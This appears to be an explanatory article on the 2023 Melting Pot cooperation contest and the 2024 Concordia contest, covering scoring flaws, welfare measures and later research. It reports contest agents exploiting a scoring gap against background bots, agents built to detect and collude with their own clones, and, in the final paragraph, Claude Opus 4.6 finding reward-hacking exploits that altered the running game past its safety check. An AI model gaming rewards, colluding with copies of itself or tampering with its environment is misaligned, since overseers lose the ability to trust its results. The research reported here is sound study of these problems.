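The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The base chance enters the prediction for every demand that a scenario lacks, and many of the labels apply to only a handful of scenarios, so most of the factors in a typical prediction are base chances. An entry that does well overall will therefore get a high base chance almost automatically. Evidence that the leaders gained their edge where cooperation wasn't needed would have to show that their lead was larger there than elsewhere. For the winner and team_4_id_17, it was larger in the case of reciprocity but not in the case of visiting.

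A "no demand" scenario may still have required cooperation. Tešić and colleagues dropped six labels, including resident, defense and flexibility, because they weren't associated with lower scores. If the leaders were good at something that a dropped label describes, that skill can only count in the model toward their base chance or one of the remaining abilities. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dropped labels may point to important abilities, but considered the data too sparse to explore this.

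The sparse labels also make the ability estimates imprecise. For prosocial newcomers, the winner's 94% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.55, and that of the low-ranked team_11_id_25 runs from 0.43 to 1.00, so it is hard to say how much better team_11_id_25 was. For several submissions, neither the profiles nor the black-box models predicted scores well, so the labels must leave out much of what affected scores. Tešić and colleagues discussed only entries for which the profile explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

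Even that test was fairly easy. They fitted the model to 653 of an entry's 816 data points and tested it on the rest. Each scenario supplied 16 points, and 653 is not a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario must have had points in both sets, and probably most of them did. If most did, the model was largely predicting new episodes of scenarios already in the fitting data, which is easier than predicting a new scenario.

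The model also leaves out the game being played, although the organizers' earlier profiles had included it. The winner's low reciprocity could therefore simply reflect bad results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Marlshmallows' agents preferred to defect and grim reciprocators like those in the public scenarios would have punished them for it. The estimate is fairly precise, with a 94% interval of 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for team_4_id_17, and the winning team's two other submissions have almost the same value. But it doesn't distinguish between agents that were poor at reciprocating in general and agents that only had a bad rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clean Up, where the public set also had reciprocating bots, the same team's rules were much more responsive to what others did.

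The reanalysis is also not independent of the contest, since all five of its authors co-wrote the contest report. Two of them, Rakshit Trivedi and Joel Leibo, helped organize the contest, and José Hernández-Orallo sat on its advisory board. They had no obvious motive to find fault with their own contest, which makes their criticism more credible. But they relied on the organizers' labels, so any mistakes in those labels affect both sets of profiles.

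## What lessons did the organizers draw, and what did they change in the next contest?

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest. Hand-written entries had exploited a gap in the scoring that the organizers hadn't expected. Ranking teams on each game separately would have stopped them from winning by doing well in only a few. Using several measures of social welfare would have done more than a single score to prevent anti-social play. Many of the same people ran a successor contest in 2024, this time for agents built on language models.

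### Were hand-written rules the problem?

The scoring didn't count the bots' rewards, which left a gap that agents could exploit. The organizers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit it, perhaps because agents that train only with copies of themselves never encounter other kinds of agents. But teams were free to train with the public bots, and some learning teams also wanted their agents to treat teammates differently from other players. MeltingTeam, for example, suggested future work on agents that predict who is a teammate and behave accordingly.

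A ban on hand-written rules would therefore only delay the problem until learning agents got better at telling bots from teammates. Changing how entries are scored would remove the incentive for every kind of entry.

### Would ranking by game have helped?

Normalized scores had no upper limit, so one outstanding game could make up for three poor ones. Here is an invented case:

| | Team A | Team B |
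|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| Game 2 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Game 3 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Game 4 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| Average score | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Average rank | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Team A wins on average score, although team B does better in three of four games and beats the best baseline's average in all of them. If the organizers had ranked the teams in each game and averaged the ranks, team B would have won.

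But ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose team C scores 1.06 in three games and −1 in the fourth. It beats team B on average rank despite failing badly in one game, which is the unevenness the organizers wanted to discourage. Capping each game's score at 1 would handle both cases, giving team B 1.0, team A 0.6 and team C 0.5. However, a cap can't separate teams that beat the baselines in every game.

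Trivedi and colleagues chart the top teams' scores in each game but don't recalculate the ranking, so it is unclear whether ranking by game would have changed the winner. Ranking by game also wouldn't protect the bots, since a team could come first in all four games by attacking them in each one.

### What would counting the bots' rewards change?

Trivedi and colleagues suggest studying the background return as a secondary measure in future contests. It would reveal the most obvious harm to outsiders, as in the earlier invented example, where agents zap the bots out of the orchard and the bots' average falls from 80 apples to 5.

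Simply adding what the bots earn to the score could reward agents for letting themselves be exploited, because some bots are aggressors. In Territory: Rooms, a team would raise the background return by letting an aggressive bot take its walls and lower it by defending itself. Likewise, a bot that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns most from players who cooperate with it. It would make more sense to count the background return only in scenarios with peaceful bots, or to compare it with what the same bots earn alongside a well-behaved reference group.

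The background return would also miss some harm. Because an idle bot in Territory: Rooms never claims a wall, it presumably earns nothing, so eliminating it wouldn't lower its return. An average also hides differences between bots.

Trivedi and colleagues also mention two measures that cover all the players. Rawlsian welfare is the reward of the worst-off player, and Nash welfare is usually the product of everyone's rewards. If two players get 9 and 1, the sum is 10, the minimum is 1 and the product is 9. If they get 5 each, the sum is still 10, but the minimum rises to 5 and the product to 25. Both measures would reflect inequality that a sum does not show. But they too could penalize a team that eliminated an aggressor in self-defense.

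### The 2024 Concordia contest

The next contest took place in autumn 2024 as part of NeurIPS. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a software framework that works like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes the action it will attempt, and a language model acting as Game Master determines the outcome.

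The contest had five substrates:

- **Reality Show:** contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different preferences try to end up in the same pub, and pubs sometimes close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join.
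- **State Formation:** two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance.

All entries ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote the "scaffolding" around it, which is the code that manages the agent's memory, does calculations and determines the model's prompts. They could still use hand-written logic, but they had to write it without knowing the details of the test scenarios.

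The organizers also labeled the demands of each substrate before the contest began, so the results couldn't influence the labels. Trivedi and colleagues don't say when they labeled the 2023 scenarios.

### Did the new score measure cooperation?

Smith and colleagues set out a protocol that scores an agent by the proportion of players who act cooperatively. This would be a big change from 2023, because an agent would no longer gain directly from exploiting others.

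In practice the change may have been smaller. According to the appendix to the same report, the organizers based cooperation scores on individual returns, with a language model scoring each agent on how the story turned out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement page, *Cooperative AI Contest*, had also promised a ranking by average returns. The organizers' justification in the appendix is that agents needed to cooperate skillfully to do well as individuals. They had relied on much the same assumption in 2023, and it turned out to be wrong for some scenarios.

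Smith and colleagues also had a language model rate agents on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, but they used these ratings to analyze the agents, not to rank them. They give no separate figures for how the background players did.

### How the entries did

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than the organizers' baseline, called the rational agent. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, when 1 meant matching the best baseline.

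Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labeled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging anti-social behavior. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tested cooperation. But they applied the coordination label only to Pub Coordination and the convention-following label only to Reality Show, so something else that made those games hard may explain the lower scores for those two labels.

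The organizers ranked entries using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which an entry gains points for doing better than another and loses points for doing worse. This addresses the problem of uneven scores, because one very high score counts as only a single win.

The top five entries and the baseline then played one another in a final round. This was a real improvement on 2023, when the only strangers were the organizers' own bots. Smith and colleagues also recalculated the first round with other methods, including Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an entry beats head to head, and Ranked Pairs, which gives priority to the most decisive head-to-head results:

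| Entry | First round, Elo | First round, Copeland | First round, Ranked Pairs | Final round, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 |

The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, would have missed a top-five cut under Ranked Pairs. Its developers designed it to look for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit. The first-round leader fell to last place in the final, below the baseline, although three other methods ranked it fourth. Doing well with the organizers' background players evidently didn't guarantee doing well with other teams' agents, but Elo ratings are noisy when entries are this close.

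### Which problem came back?

Overfitting seems to have recurred. Several participants told the organizers that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues say this may mean that agents were overfitted to particular scenarios, but they don't say how large the drop was.

Other explanations are possible. Some of the final scenarios were a different kind of test because their background players offered no opportunity to cooperate. Some participants also complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. The organizers used only 14 held-out scenarios, all variations on the same five substrates, so they only partly followed their own advice to make scenarios more varied.

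Some teams again built agents that tried to recognize their own side. Secret AIgent was designed to detect clones of itself and cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. This time neither agent did well. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 by Elo, both below the baseline. That could be because the new scoring rewarded favoritism less, or because the two agents were weak in other ways.

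Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, and Smith and colleagues note that it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well today's much stronger models would cooperate.

### Has anyone solved Melting Pot since?

In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues wrote that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem". Researchers have reported progress since then, but much of it is on questions other than cooperation with strangers.

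The method closest to the contest's aim comes from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. It stores examples of how teammates and opponents behave, retrieves the relevant ones during play, and uses them to adjust the agent's neural network. They report that it beat established methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents in tests that included Melting Pot.

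*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher rewards than its baselines in Melting Pot games with two to eight agents. It measures the average reward across all agents, which doesn't show how a trained group treats outsiders. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) gives its best method a score of 100% in three games, including Clean Up. But in each game the best of the seven methods compared has 100% and the worst has 0%, so 100% probably just means that a method ranked first.

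### Language models that write the rules

Hand-written rules won the 2023 contest, and language models can now write such rules. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs for two games, one of them a ten-player version of Clean Up in which players lose a point for cleaning. After each attempt, the model received its program's results and revised the program.

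Some runs gave the model only the average reward. Others added measures of efficiency (total reward per time step), equality, sustainability (how late in the game players still collect rewards) and peace. In Clean Up, the extra measures raised Gemini's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and Claude's from 1.14 to 1.37. Gallego argues that the extra measures helped because a low reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many, while low sustainability points to too few and low equality to too many. The explanation is plausible, but each setting had only three runs, and Gemini's results with and without the extra measures overlapped.

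In a follow-up, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had a coding agent redesign the whole process, including the prompts and feedback. In some runs its target was the total reward, and in others the reward of the worst-off player. These are the average results for Clean Up, with efficiency converted to points per player:

| Model writing the programs | Target | Average player | Worst-off player |
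|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 320 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off player | 316 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 312 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off player | 257 | 179 |

When the target was total reward, some players had to clean all the time. When the target was the worst-off player's reward, the coding agent added a way to share the cleaning in all four runs, usually by having players take turns. This supports the organizers' view that the choice of welfare measure matters. It doesn't show that a better measure would protect strangers, because one program controlled all ten players.

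Cheating can also produce good scores on several welfare measures. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego found no reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) in the ordinary runs. But when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits in Clean Up, it found five. The programs had direct access to the running game, and the safety check didn't stop them from changing it. One exploit made apples appear at every step. Against nine simple opponents, it raised the cheating player's reward from 17 to 999. The other players could eat the extra apples too, so efficiency rose to 5.99, higher than any program achieved without cheating, and sustainability was also high.
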